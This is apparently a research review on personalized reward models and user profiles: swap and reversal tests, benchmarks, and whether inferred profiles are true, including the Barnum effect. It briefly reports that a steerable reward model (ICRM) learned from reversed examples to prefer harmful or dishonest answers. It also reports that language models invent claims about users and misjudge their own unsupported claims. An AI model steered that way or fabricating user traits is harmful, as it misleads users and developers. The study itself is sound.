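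A reward model may act on profiles even if its accuracy doesn't change. Suppose a model gets 640 of 1,000 pairs right without profiles. If adding them corrects 50 predictions and makes 50 others wrong, it still gets 640 right. SynthesizeMe's profiles hardly changed the accuracy of trained reward models. This could be because the models ignored the profiles, or because they used profiles that were no better than guesses.

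### Four changes to the description

Researchers can learn more by changing the description while keeping the prompt and both responses the same. The table shows four such tests for a user whose profile reads "prefers short answers, even if they leave things out".

| Test | What the model receives instead | What should happen if it acts on the description | What the test isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
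| Deletion | No profile | Accuracy falls, if the profile is right | The total effect of adding the text |
| Swap | Another user's profile | Accuracy falls below that with the user's own profile | The part of the effect that depends on whose profile it is |
| Reversal | "Prefers long answers that cover everything" | Predictions change wherever length decided them | Whether the model follows the direction of the preference or only registers its subject |
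| Paraphrase | "Likes brevity, even at the cost of completeness" | Predictions stay the same | Whether the model depends on the meaning or on the exact words |

Deletion and the swap work best together, because they split the gain from a profile into two parts:

total gain = generic effect + personal effect

generic effect = accuracy with another user's profile − accuracy with no profile

personal effect = accuracy with the user's own profile − accuracy with another user's

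A small personal effect is still ambiguous. If two profiles both describe someone who likes clear, accurate answers, exchanging them changes little, even for a model that follows every word. Reversal avoids this problem, since the new description contradicts the old one. But some statements have no sensible opposite. ("Prefers accurate answers" would become "prefers inaccurate answers", and a reward model has good reason to resist that.)

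Reversing the description of a user's taste shouldn't change every prediction. If response A leads by Δq in shared quality and by Δt in this user's taste, the reversal changes its total lead from Δq + Δt to Δq − Δt, so the prediction changes only if Δt is greater than Δq. For example, people who like short answers and people who like long ones will both usually pick a correct long answer over a wrong short one. Researchers should therefore compare the share of predictions that change with the share that ought to change, which may be well below 100%.

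Paraphrase tests need a baseline too, because Clifford and colleagues found that LLM judges can contradict themselves even when the prompt is unchanged. A fair test would also run the original profile twice, and attribute to the wording only changes beyond those seen between the two identical runs.

### Reversing the labels on raw examples

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues published a reversal test of reward models that read raw examples. Each simulated user's history consisted of four past pairs of responses. The researchers swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in some or all of the pairs without changing the responses' text.

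To make sure that altering the history really changed the correct prediction, they used the rules that define the simulated users to find every user whose choices would match the altered history. They kept that history only if at least one user matched and every matching user would choose the other response on the new pair. They then counted how often the model changed a prediction that had been correct with the original labels, which a perfect model would always do.

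The reward models changed only 14% of these predictions on average across three data sets and two small language models. Adding the examples had brought accuracy on the training pairs of UltraFeedback-P2 close to 100%, so the models evidently used something in them, but seldom which response the user had chosen. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on easier cues, such as which questions the user had been asked before.

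The researchers also instructed the model, in both training and testing, to compare the chosen and rejected responses and infer what the user likes. This didn't reliably help. It raised the share of changed predictions from 6.8% to 9.0% on UltraFeedback-P2, but lowered it from 20.8% to 8.2% on UltraFeedback-P4, where accuracy also fell by 1.7 points.

The low figure on UltraFeedback-P2 adds less to the accuracy results than it may seem to. Suppose the two kinds of user disagree on every pair, and the model judges each pair twice, once with each kind of user's history. If its prediction stays the same, it is right for one user and wrong for the other. If it switches in the right direction, it is right for both, and if it switches in the wrong direction, it is wrong for both. Therefore

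accuracy = 50% + ½ × (share of right switches − share of wrong switches)

The reward model with raw examples scored 53.3%, so right switches outnumbered wrong ones by less than 7% of the pairs. On data like this, accuracy alone shows whether a model uses the user information, and this model had barely learned to. The reversal test therefore doesn't show that a model that predicts well from raw examples would also miss the labels. The test is most informative on data where a model can score well without knowing the user, as it can on most real choices.

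P-TTT, the method that writes the difference between chosen and rejected responses into the model's weights, changed 78% of its correct predictions. Its design makes this likely. Wang and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that reversing all the labels gives the history an equal and opposite effect on the gap between two responses. If the original history added 0.9 points to response A's lead, the reversed history subtracts 0.9. The prediction may not change if A was far enough ahead without any history, or if the researchers reversed only some of the labels.

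These findings all concern raw examples, simulated users, and models with 0.5 or 1 billion parameters. A written profile states the preference outright, so the reward model doesn't have to track which response was labeled "chosen" and which "rejected." That removes one source of error, but a model can still fail to use the profile or apply it badly.

### Swapping in someone else's history

*APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a swap test on real online shoppers. Language models predicted which product a shopper bought after searching and looking at several alternatives. The models could use the shopper's earlier activity on the same platform, such as products ordered and videos watched. To check whether the models had simply memorized which products go with which searches, Yang and colleagues took 500 shopping sessions and replaced each shopper's history with one of the same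 length from a different person. The table shows how often the models picked the purchased product over an alternative the shopper had viewed.

| History given to the model | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 70.8% | 69.1% |
| Another shopper's | 67.7% | 68.1% | 68.5% |
| The shopper's own | 79.3% | 83.1% | 79.5% |

For GPT-5.2, the total gain of 12.3 points is the sum of a generic effect of −2.7 and a personal effect of +15.0. The other two models show the same pattern. Adding text about a stranger had no benefit or slightly reduced performance, so the gain came from having the right person's history.

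However, the swap doesn't show that the models had inferred anyone's taste. The substitute histories matched the originals in length, but not necessarily in the kinds of product they covered. If a shopper has bought three face creams from one brand, those purchases help a lot in predicting the fourth, while a stranger's toy purchases don't help at all. A stricter control would use the history of another person who had also bought face cream.

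Yang and colleagues also tested something close to a written profile. A language model read the search and the history, without seeing the products on offer, and listed the shopper's preferences. Adding these preferences raised accuracy on pairs from 67% to 81%. The test compared results with and without the preferences but didn't swap in another shopper's, so it doesn't separate the generic effect from the personal one. In a smaller check on 100 sessions, two people who judged pairs using AI-written history summaries picked the purchased product 87.6% of the time, compared with 83.1% for GPT-5.2. The model may therefore not have used all the available information.

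Picking out the purchased product from everything the shopper had viewed, about 14 products on average, was much harder. GPT-5.2 ranked it first in 25.4% of sessions with the raw history and in 25.3% with the extracted preferences. Two weaker models gained one or two points from the extracted preferences.

For choices between chatbot responses, an experiment with P-GenRM roughly tests the effect of swapping a user's information for other people's. Zhang and colleagues had the model score responses using only the histories and preferences of the eight people most similar to the user. The fairest comparison is with eight evaluations based on the user's own history, since averaging several evaluations improves accuracy by itself. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy was 73.6% with the user's own history and 66.9% with the similar users'. On PRISM, it was 65.8% and 57.7%. The model's accuracy clearly depends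 on whose information it receives, even when the substitutes have similar preferences.

When given other people's information, P-GenRM scored below the 63.3% that an ordinary reward model of the same size reached on PRISM with no user information. A model that relies on the description will make mistakes when the description belongs to somebody else. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the written persona, though, because it also changed the past choices, and a user's own history is more likely to share a subject with the new conversation.

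### When the description is correct

An inferred profile may be wrong, so a reward model may fail to benefit from it even if the model can act on an accurate description. Nam and colleagues avoided this problem in tests that gave reward models a simulated user's true preference.

Giving three reward models the true description raised their accuracy from 57–59% to 68–69% on UltraFeedback-P2 and from 54–56% to 71–74% on UltraFeedback-P4. The models therefore acted on the description to some extent, but they still got roughly three pairs in ten wrong for users who follow a fixed rule.

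One possible reason is that the models gave the description too little weight. Another is that they followed it but failed to identify which response was better by that standard. The labels depend on UltraFeedback's separate scores for qualities such as honesty, which the reward model has to estimate from the text because it never receives them. Giving the model the other user's description on disputed pairs would distinguish the two explanations. If its prediction changes on nearly every pair, it is responding to the description but estimating honesty poorly. If its prediction rarely changes, it is giving the description too little weight.

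When the training data contains only two descriptions, the model could reach high accuracy with a correct description by treating the two as arbitrary labels, without using the words in their ordinary sense. On Pets, the model trained on cats and dogs also scored perfectly for rabbits and birds, which rules this out for a simple preference.

A correct description also helps more when it closely fits the question. The near-perfect scores on Personalized RewardBench came from descriptions of what the person wanted from that particular answer. If the description gives only a general preference, such as honesty, the model has to infer much more about what the person wants here.

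No description of a real person is guaranteed to be correct, but participants' own statements come closest. In Zhang and colleagues' preliminary test on PRISM, stated wishes, quality ratings and an inferred persona together raised o3's accuracy by only 3.8 points. That is a little less than the sum of their separate gains, so each seems to contribute something the others don't.

The test did not include a swap, in which the model would get one person's statement and predict another person's choices. Some of the statements could help predict almost anyone's choices. One participant wanted the AI to be kind, respectful and truthful, and in another set of ratings, helpfulness scored 100 out of 100 and factuality 98. Part of the 3.8-point difference may therefore come from preferences that most people share. Zhang and colleagues used 15% of the data and averaged five runs, but gave no margins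 of error for these figures.

### A benchmark with the persona supplied

In *PersonaFeedback*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) test how well models use a description when they don't have to infer it. They wrote 200 detailed personas, starting from 20 real people's profiles, and gave them to the models. Each of the 8,298 test cases has a question and two answers. Nine people judged which answer was more helpful and suited the persona better, so the description the model receives is correct by definition.

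In the easy cases, the worse answer doesn't fit the persona or is more general. In the medium and hard cases, both answers are personalized to similar degrees, and the hard cases are those on which the human judges agreed only moderately. On questions written for a particular persona, GPT-4.1 got 91% of the easy cases right, 77% of the medium ones and 69% of the hard ones.

Removing the persona lowered accuracy on all the tasks. Replacing it with relevant pieces of the persona's raw "memory", such as posts on subjects the persona would like, was usually no better than giving the models nothing. An explicit description was evidently easier to use than fragments from which the models had to infer one.

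But a model can achieve much of the accuracy on this benchmark without any personalization. Tao and colleagues used a reward model called QRM to rate each answer on five general qualities. On the questions written for particular personas, picking the answer rated more helpful was right 70% of the time. In the easy cases, picking the answer rated more verbose was right 84% of the time.

QRM's overall score, with the persona supplied, did no better than its helpfulness rating:

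| Questions written for a persona | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRM's helpfulness rating | 78% | 71% | 65% |
| QRM's overall score | 77% | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 77% | 69% |

These figures give no evidence that QRM acted on the persona. GPT-4.1 did better, but it is also a stronger judge in general, so its lead doesn't measure only how much it acted on the persona.

Tao and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the ratings. They found little correlation between the ratings of the five qualities and whether people chose an answer, and they take this as a sign that their benchmark measures something distinct. However, they calculated the correlations over all answers to all questions. An answer can have a low helpfulness rating because the question is difficult and still be the better of its pair. The relevant comparison is within pairs, where the general ratings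 did well.

### Training on choices that depend on the description

A reward model learns to use a description only if doing so lowers its training loss. Suppose the same two responses appear twice in the training data. With description 1 the user picks A, and with description 2 the user picks B. If d₁ and d₂ are A's leads in the two cases, the loss is

−log σ(d₁) − log σ(−d₂)

Each response is preferred under one of the two descriptions, so a model can't do well by judging general quality alone. A model that ignores the description must give A the same lead both times, and its loss is lowest, at 1.39, when that lead is zero. A model that gives A a lead of 3 with description 1 and −3 with description 2 lowers the loss to 0.10.

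The training data that Tao and colleagues made lacks this property. It has 10,000 pairs in which the chosen response comes from a model that was given the persona and the rejected response from one that wasn't. They trained on these pairs together with 3,632 pairs chosen for general helpfulness, and compared this with training on the helpfulness pairs alone. The table gives accuracy in percent on questions written for a persona.

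| Reward model | Training pairs | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Helpfulness only | 33.6 | 61.6 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Helpfulness and persona | 85.9 | 68.3 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Helpfulness only | 59.6 | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Helpfulness and persona | 88.7 | 71.2 | 64.8 |
| Gemma 2B | Helpfulness only | 71.7 | 64.2 | 57.3 |
| Gemma 2B | Helpfulness and persona | 88.5 | 71.5 | 61.0 |

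The gains are very large on the easy cases, about seven points on the medium ones and only two to four on the hard ones. One would expect this if the models had mainly learned to prefer answers that look personalized. An answer that mentions a morning run and a favorite café would then score well with any persona. Using answers written for a different persona as the rejected examples in training would prevent this.

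Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Reward*, come closer to the ideal. Their reward models take a written criterion as part of the input and handle images, video and audio as well as text. Most of the training data is 248,000 ordinary preference pairs. For another 69,000, GPT-4o was given an existing pair and wrote a preference that would favor one of the two responses, possibly the one people had originally rejected. Three other models checked that the stated preference matched the new label. Because the response that is better in general can lose in these pairs, the model has to use the criterion to predict the label.

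For testing, three annotators wrote criteria and labeled 3,725 pairs, with ties allowed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most accurate of the existing models tested, got 66.5% right. The reward model by Jin and colleagues got 65.4%, or 73.7% without the ties. It improved by 20% over the model they started from, but that gain reflects both kinds of training data. They describe the pairs with written preferences as crucial for making scores adapt to what a user asks for. Each criterion applies directly to the responses being judged, so it is easier to follow than a general profile that must be applied to a new subject.

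### Reward models that users can steer

Another approach trains a reward model to adapt to the examples in its input. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) call their version Variational In-Context Reward Modeling (ICRM) in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*. During training, each pair comes with 1 to 16 example pairs, from which the model must infer what counts as better.

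ICRM outputs two numbers for each response: a score and a measure of how much evidence supports it. The scores give the probability p that a user prefers A, just as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The evidence determines how sure the model is of p. Training rewards correct predictions but also penalizes confidence, and the penalty shrinks as the number of examples N grows. With the settings that Hong and colleagues chose, the ideal probability for the response that users prefer is

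p = (1 + 10N) / (2 + 10N)

This is 92% with one example and 99.4% with 16. The model thus learns to hold back when it has little to go on.

One test of ICRM used pairs in which one response is safer, more honest or more helpful than the other. When the labels on the examples were reversed, ICRM followed the reversed standard more often as the number of examples grew, with up to 89% accuracy. It did so even when this meant preferring harmful or dishonest answers, which a company would have to guard against. On a general benchmark, ICRM's accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64, while two ordinary reward models gained nothing from the same kind of examples.

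The researchers also varied the fraction of labels they reversed, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, and checked whether the model followed the reversed standard on the same fraction of new pairs. The table shows the average gap between these two fractions, in percentage points, on a set of safety comparisons. The ordinary version was trained on the same examples but with the plain Bradley-Terry loss.

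| Examples in the input | Ordinary loss | ICRM |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 24 |
| 16 | 27 | 13 |
| 32 | 26 | 10 |

Putting examples into the training input therefore did not by itself make the model respond in proportion. The penalty on confidence made most of the difference, since ICRM without it did about as badly as the ordinary loss. However, ICRM was hardly better with four examples, which is about as many as the median Chatbot Arena user can provide.

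A small gap isn't always better for personalization. If three of a user's ten choices contradict the other seven because the user was careless, the most accurate approach is to predict in line with the seven every time, rather than 70% of the time. Matching the fractions makes sense only if the minority of choices reflects a real difference in preference, such as on certain subjects.

ICRM learns from examples, and the criteria in Omni-Reward are correct by design. An inferred profile can be wrong, so making a reward model more responsive to it can make the model's predictions worse. If a model without user information predicts 64% of choices correctly, always following the profile improves on that only if the profile favors the right response more than 64% of the time.

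## Is the profile true of the user or merely plausible?

A profile can predict a user's choices correctly and still be false. Suppose a user has made three choices. Each time, the answer they picked was longer than the other one, cited more sources and contained more caveats. A language model could write any of these profiles:

- "Prefers long, detailed answers."
- "Wants sources for factual claims."
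- "Likes caution and distrusts overconfident answers."

Each profile predicts all three choices. Any combination of the three traits also predicts them, which makes seven profiles. A user with none of these tastes might also have made the same choices, if the longer answer happened to be better each time.

Bayes' rule shows why the choices can't settle the matter:

P(profile | choices) ∝ P(profile) × P(choices | profile)

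If the three profiles make the choices equally probable, the last factor is the same for all of them, so the choices don't change the profiles' relative probabilities. A language model that picks the profile about sources is therefore relying on its assumptions about people in general.

The profiles lead to different predictions only when length, sources and caution come apart.

| New pair | "Prefers long answers" | "Wants sources" | "Likes caution" |
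|---|---|---|---|
| Long, without sources or caveats, v short, with both | Long answer | Short answer | Short answer |
| Sources but no caveats v caveats but no sources, same length | No prediction | Answer with sources | Answer with caveats |

The three choices show only that the user picked the longer, better sourced and more cautious answer each time, not which of these qualities mattered. That is a clumsy description, and a model instructed to write a concise persona is unlikely to produce it.

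### An explanation for either choice

Language models can explain choices very well, including choices that nobody made. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models prompts with two responses each, one that people had preferred and one they had rejected. For each response, they asked the models to describe in one sentence a user who would prefer it.

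In one example, the model wrote plausible profiles for two opposite preferences. The prompt asked whether brownies would be okay for a school cake drive. The preferred response was a plain yes, while the rejected one added that the brownies might need individual packaging. The model explained a preference for the plain yes by describing a user who values simplicity and wants direct answers, and the opposite preference by describing a practical user who likes responses that cover logistics.

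Balepur and colleagues checked the descriptions by having GPT-4o read each one and pick the response that such a user would prefer. With descriptions written by Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o picked the intended response 91% of the time, and the rate was only six points lower for descriptions of users who would prefer the rejected response than for the others. GPT-4o also rated the two kinds of description about equally good on three of the four data sets. A doctoral student who read 80 descriptions found both kinds plausible, but expected the ones written for rejected responses to fit fewer people. The researchers had left out harmful and badly received responses, for which a sympathetic description would have been harder to write.

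These descriptions were meant as training data for chatbots that adapt to different users, so it's useful that both kinds of user could exist. But this makes it harder to infer what one particular user is like. Suppose the success rates are 94% for preferred responses and 88% for rejected ones, and a database error has reversed a user's choice. The model will still produce an explanation that passes GPT-4o's check 88% of the time. A convincing explanation is therefore almost no evidence that the choice was recorded correctly, let alone that the user made it for the stated reason.

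The descriptions were more informative across a whole data set. On BeaverTails, a collection of advice questions, "meticulous" appeared almost only in descriptions written for preferred responses and "to-the-point" only in those written for rejected ones, which suggests that its labelers tended to favor longer answers. Detecting a tendency like that takes hundreds of pairs, but a single user's history has only a handful.

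### Does a profile fit its own user better than a stranger?

Ryan and colleagues compared SynthesizeMe's profiles with the sentence or two in which PRISM participants had stated what they most wanted from a language model. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether a profile was a "strong match" for its own user's statement, and whether it was a "strong match" for a randomly selected participant's statement.

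When Llama 3.3 70B wrote the profiles, 56.1% matched their own user's statement and 46 to 47% matched a random participant's, a statistically significant difference. The 8B model's profiles matched their own user's statement 50.2% of the time and a random participant's about 46 to 47% of the time. The 3B model's profiles matched their own user's statement only 26.5% of the time, but still more often than they matched a random participant's.

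To see how much a match reveals, suppose someone hands us a profile by the 70B model and a statement, and there is an even chance that they belong to the same person. Taking 46.5% as the rate for strangers, the probability after GPT-4o-mini reports a match is

P(same person | match) = 0.561 / (0.561 + 0.465) = 55%

A match raises our probability from 50% to 55%, and if there is no match, it falls to 45%. For the 8B model, a match raises it to 52%.

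The gap also gives a rough estimate. If some profiles always matched their own user's statement and the rest matched it no more often than a stranger's, the first group would make up (56.1 − 46.5) / (100 − 46.5), or 18%, of all profiles.

The other 82% could still be true. If a profile describes someone who wants accurate answers, and the random participant had also asked for accurate answers, GPT-4o-mini's reported match is correct. The high rate for strangers could come from vague profiles, vague statements or a lenient judge, and probably all three contribute. The test measures how well a profile distinguishes its user from others, and a profile can be true without doing that. Ryan and colleagues conclude that the profiles overlap reasonably with users' actual preferences, but the figures support a weaker claim, that the larger models' profiles contain a little information about the particular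 user.

Inferred profiles can be similar across users, as those of Chatbot Arena users show. Ryan and colleagues used a language model to group these profiles by theme, allowing each profile to belong to several groups. The analytical depth group had 93 profiles, structured information 82, curiosity 79, and accuracy and precision 73. Only 8 profiles mentioned humor. The benchmark contains 131 Arena users, so if each had one profile, analytical depth would describe 71% of them. Perhaps people who compare chatbots for fun do share these preferences, but a reward model trained on their votes will already have learned them.

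### Descriptions that fit almost anyone

This problem also arises in psychology. Forer (1949) argued in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* that many personality descriptions are so general that they apply to everyone. He pointed out that all vertebrates have two eyes, so having two eyes doesn't help distinguish one vertebrate from another.

Dickson and Kelly's review *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment* describes how Forer tested the idea on his introductory psychology class. He gave every student the same personality description, taken largely from a newsstand astrology book, and asked each to rate how accurately it described them, from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect). The average rating was 4.3. Only five students rated it below 4, and none rated it below 2. Psychologists now call this the Forer effect or the Barnum effect, after the showman P. T. Barnum.

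The students may have been right about the description, since vague statements can be true of most people, but their ratings couldn't show that Forer had learned anything about them individually. Nor can a company show that it has learned about individual users by reporting that most of them agree with their profiles. A better test would have each person rate their own profile and a stranger's without knowing which is which. The difference between the two ratings would measure what the method had learned about that person, much as a swap test does for a reward model.

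Descriptions by AI systems seem to have the same effect. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) gave people fictitious AI predictions about themselves and found that positive ones seemed more valid, personal, reliable and useful. In *Divination by Prompt* (2026), many users of a Chinese social network who had asked the chatbot DeepSeek to tell their fortunes called the results highly accurate, sometimes "scarily" so. The study attributes much of this to the Barnum effect and to people's habit of fitting general statements to their own lives. It adds that people are more eager to post about a strikingly accurate reading than an inaccurate one. Inferred profiles are also likely to seem accurate, because they are usually flattering and few people will object to being described as curious, analytical and fond of accuracy.

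### Claims that go beyond the evidence

A generic statement is likely to be true, but a profile can also contain specific claims that have no basis in anything the user said or did. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) measured how often language models make such claims. It used 150 personas, nearly all taken from an existing data set or generated by a language model, each with 15 attributes such as job, hobbies and living situation. The models received only three facts about each persona. In one case, the user worked as a software engineer, had gone rock climbing last weekend and had a cat that knocked over the morning's coffee.

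Twelve models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then did six tasks for each user, such as choosing a birthday present, writing a dating profile and describing the user's home. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, extracted 143,616 claims about the users from the results and sorted them into four categories. The shares below are averages over the twelve models.

| Category | Basis | Example | Share |
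|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates a given fact | The user enjoys rock climbing | 25.9% |
| Reasonable | One common-sense step from a fact | A user who watched anime until 4 a.m. might be a night owl | 32.5% |
| Stereotype | The user's job or group | A software engineer's home has a modern, functional design | 10.5% |
| Fabricated | None | A climber with a cat is looking for a partner who loves adventure | 31.1% |

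According to the paper's text, 24 to 31% of the claims were grounded. The results for the individual models confirm this, with a range from 23.6% for Qwen3-8B to 30.9% for GPT-5.4-nano. (A breakdown by task covers the same claims but works out at 23.4% grounded overall, compared with 25.7% in the breakdown by model. One of the two must contain a small error.)

Sun and colleagues' main measure is the share of a model's claims about users that are stereotyped or fabricated. It averaged 41.6%, ranging from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B. About another third of all claims were reasonable inferences, which the researchers consider acceptable. They include these inferences when they conclude that users never communicated roughly three-quarters of what a model "knows" about them, which is right if it means that users didn't state these things outright.

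An unsupported claim may still be true. Claude Opus 4.7 had to assign the categories from the three facts alone, so a correct guess about someone's home still counted as fabricated. The sorting seems fairly reliable, though only one person checked it. Without seeing the model's labels, that annotator put 89.8% of a sample of 400 claims in the same category as the model did.

The rate also depended heavily on the task. It was 57.8% for describing the user's home, 48.2% for writing a letter of recommendation, and 27.0% for choosing a present. Describing a home you know nothing about requires making things up, and a letter of recommendation has to mention achievements. These tasks pushed the models to invent details, so the rates are probably higher than they would be for a plain profile.

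In a part of the study closer to profile writing, the models listed what they could infer from the three facts, marked each item as stated or inferred, and explained their reasoning. Only 0.7 to 4.6% of these items were incorrect. Sun and colleagues contrast this with the 41.6%, although an unsupported claim is not the same as an incorrect one. The result still suggests that a profile writer should have to give evidence for every statement. But these models started from facts that the users had stated plainly, and a preference pair is much weaker evidence.

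Models made fewer unsupported claims about people who defied stereotypes, such as a male kindergarten teacher who knits and deadlifts 500 pounds. The rate of unsupported claims was 37.0% for this group and 44.8% for people who fitted the stereotypes, and it was lower for the first group in all twelve models. Perhaps an unusual combination of facts makes standard assumptions less likely.

Having models check their own claims gave mixed results. Qwen3-8B classed 13.0% of its claims as unsupported, while the independent judge classed 48.7% as unsupported. Kimi K2.5 classed more of its claims as unsupported than the judge did (58.2% versus 43.1%). Across the twelve models, those that classed fewer of their own claims as unsupported tended to have more by the judge's count, but the correlation of −0.60 is uncertain with so few models (95% interval −0.90 to +0.06). For most individual models, self-checking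 was fairly good at identifying which answers contained the most unsupported claims. It could therefore help a developer filter one model's profiles, but it's a poor way to choose between models.

Unsupported statements can also accumulate when a model updates a profile over time. In a small pilot with two users, GPT-5.5 had stored an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first message and 125 after the eighth. One user's profile kept the attribute "urban professional lifestyle" even after the user described visiting a big city for the first time for fun. The prompt told the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, so some growth was inevitable.

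### When users describe themselves

Language models can write accurate profiles when the source contains the facts. In *Wiki-Talkie*, Fucci, Bacciu and colleagues (2026) had a model write profiles of Wikipedia editors from the pages where the editors introduce themselves. One of the researchers then compared 50 profiles, ten in each of five languages, with the original pages.

All 50 profiles contained relevant information that the page supported. The errors were small. One profile gave "42 years" where the page had 45, one omitted the articles an editor had worked on, and one treated the editor's username as someone else's. A sample of 50 could still have missed serious distortions in up to about 6% of all profiles. Even so, the results differ sharply from those in *The Personalization Mirage*.

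The main difference is the task. The Wikipedia profiles summarize what people wrote about themselves, and the prompt limited the model to explicit information and required "unknown" for missing details. A profile based on preference pairs has no such text to summarize, so every statement about the user's taste is an inference, and "unknown" would often be the right entry.

Fucci and colleagues also had the model infer eight traits of each editor's behavior, such as how they handle disagreement, from comments in up to 50 discussions. This is closer to inferring a taste from choices. The model had to justify each trait but could answer "not deducible". A researcher audited 400 traits, and the paper reports that the researcher could trace the trait back to the justification "in only 7 cases". Judging by the rest of the passage, this appears to be a slip, and the trait and justification failed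 to fit together in only 7 cases. Even then, the audit checked the traits against the model's justifications, which is an easier test than checking them against the comments.

Accurate profiles were not very useful for predicting behavior. When language models wrote an editor's next comment, samples of the editor's earlier comments helped more than the profile did. A profile may describe an editor's profession and interests correctly and still reveal little about how that person argues. So a profile's truth and its predictive value have to be tested separately.

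### Four ways to test whether a profile is true

Nobody can observe a person's preferences directly, so every test compares the profile with something else that should agree with it if the profile is true. The table shows how each test can go wrong.

| What to compare the profile with | A false profile can pass because | A true profile can fail because |
|---|---|---|
| What the user says they want | Both are vague | People may misreport what drives their choices |
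| Held-out choices | Another trait goes along with the one it names | The choices are noisy, or the trait plays no part in them |
| The user's verdict on the profile | It is flattering or fits everyone | The user finds the truth unwelcome |
| New choices designed to separate rival profiles | The two responses differ in some other way too | The user chooses inconsistently, or the pair is artificial |

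Stated wishes are easy to collect and don't depend on the language model's interpretation of behavior. But people don't always know why they choose as they do, as the PRISM survey suggested, and some give answers they think reflect well on them. Someone may ask for brief, neutral answers and then regularly pick long ones that agree with their opinions. A profile that recorded this habit would accurately describe the user's choices but contradict what the user said they wanted.

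Held-out choices measure behavior directly, and they are the right test if the profile is only meant to predict choices. They are a weaker test of whether the profile is true. A worthless explanation can pass a small validation set by luck, and even a larger set can't distinguish between traits that always occur together.

Designed choices deal with this problem by changing one trait and leaving the others alone. For example, a user could choose between the same answer with and without its sources, or between a long and a short version with the same number of caveats. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to test explanations of reward models. A language model reads two responses that a reward model scored differently and proposes a reason for the difference. Another step adds the proposed feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring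 one, changing as little else as possible. If the reason is correct, the lower score should rise and the higher score should fall.

GPT-4o's explanations passed both parts of this test only 35 to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model, but they correctly predicted which response the reward model preferred 75 to 79% of the time. He and colleagues then trained smaller models to propose reasons that pass the test, which raised the pass rate to between 38 and 48% and the prediction accuracy to between 82 and 92%. An explanation can therefore predict preferences well even when the feature it names isn't what affects the score. Some correct explanations probably also failed the test, because a rewrite can add a feature clumsily or change something else by accident.

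Testing a person this way is harder than testing a reward model, which gives the same score every time and can rate any number of rewritten responses. People get tired and sometimes change their minds. Suppose a user follows their real taste in 80% of designed choices. If two profiles are equally likely and predict opposite choices, one choice makes the favored profile 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 times as likely as the other, or 80% probable. Two choices that point the same way raise this to 94%, and three raise it to 98%. Separating a few rival profiles might take only a handful of well-designed pairs, far fewer than a developer would need from ordinary conversations.

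The pairs must still be natural. If an answer is made longer without new content, a user who likes long answers for their detail will reject it, and the test would then count against a correct profile.

### Asking users and letting them correct the profile

It may be quicker to ask the user whether the length, the sources or the caveats mattered. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested a system that asks such questions. Participants watched an agent collect apples in a small grid world where each agent owns an orchard, then explained whether its behavior was respectful. GPT-3.5 read the explanations, proposed which features the participant was using to decide, suggested others, and asked for a reaction. It then judged new scenes using the whole conversation, without condensing it into a profile.

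With 21 participants, the system reached a balanced accuracy of 68% (the average of its accuracy on respectful and disrespectful scenes). A version that had the participants' explanations but not the discussion of features reached 59%. In a second study, nine participants decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. The full system reached 65% and the version without the discussion reached 53%. A small neural network trained on 30 of each person's decisions reached 79%, though the dialogue had used only six examples. The dialogues lasted 16 to 18 minutes on average, which is a long time to ask of someone who only wants better answers from a chatbot.

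The conversations also led several participants to revise their definition of respect, after the system mentioned features they hadn't considered. Blair and colleagues see this as a benefit, because reflection helps people work out what they value. But it also makes it harder to test whether a profile is true. The participants labeled the test scenes after the dialogue, so a suggestion that was false when the system made it could have become true by then. Both versions had to predict these later labels, but only one had access to the full conversation, so part of its lead may reflect the system's influence on the participants. One participant in the car study also admitted to deciding hard cases by "first instinct" or "vibes". In such cases, a profile may have no stated criterion to match.

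Users can instead correct a finished set of inferences. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model had inferred from their chat histories about their identity, personality, interests, habits, relationships and goals. Each participant rated about 12 inferences, half of which the participant had found striking and half of which the system ranked as most sensitive.

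Participants rated 77.2% of the 215 inferences as accurate, 7.0% as neutral, and about 16% as wrong. This is much better than the figures in *The Personalization Mirage* would suggest, but the language model had long histories to work with instead of three facts. The study also didn't control for the Barnum effect by having people rate inferences about a stranger, so it's unclear how many of the inferences rated accurate would have suited most people who use ChatGPT every day.

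The system mistakenly took a detail from a job advertisement that one participant had pasted into the chat and treated it as a fact about that person. It gave another participant somebody else's name. A third objected that it had turned a single request into a habit: "I only asked you one time." Inferring that someone is a night owl from one late night of anime is a similar generalization, but *The Personalization Mirage* counts it as reasonable. Users may judge their own profiles more strictly than an outside observer would, and with better information.

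Participants could spot such errors because the interface linked every inference to the messages behind it. A written profile could do the same by linking each statement to the choices that suggested it. If "Wants sources" were linked to three pairs in which the answer with more sources was also the longer one, the user could see that the evidence was weak.

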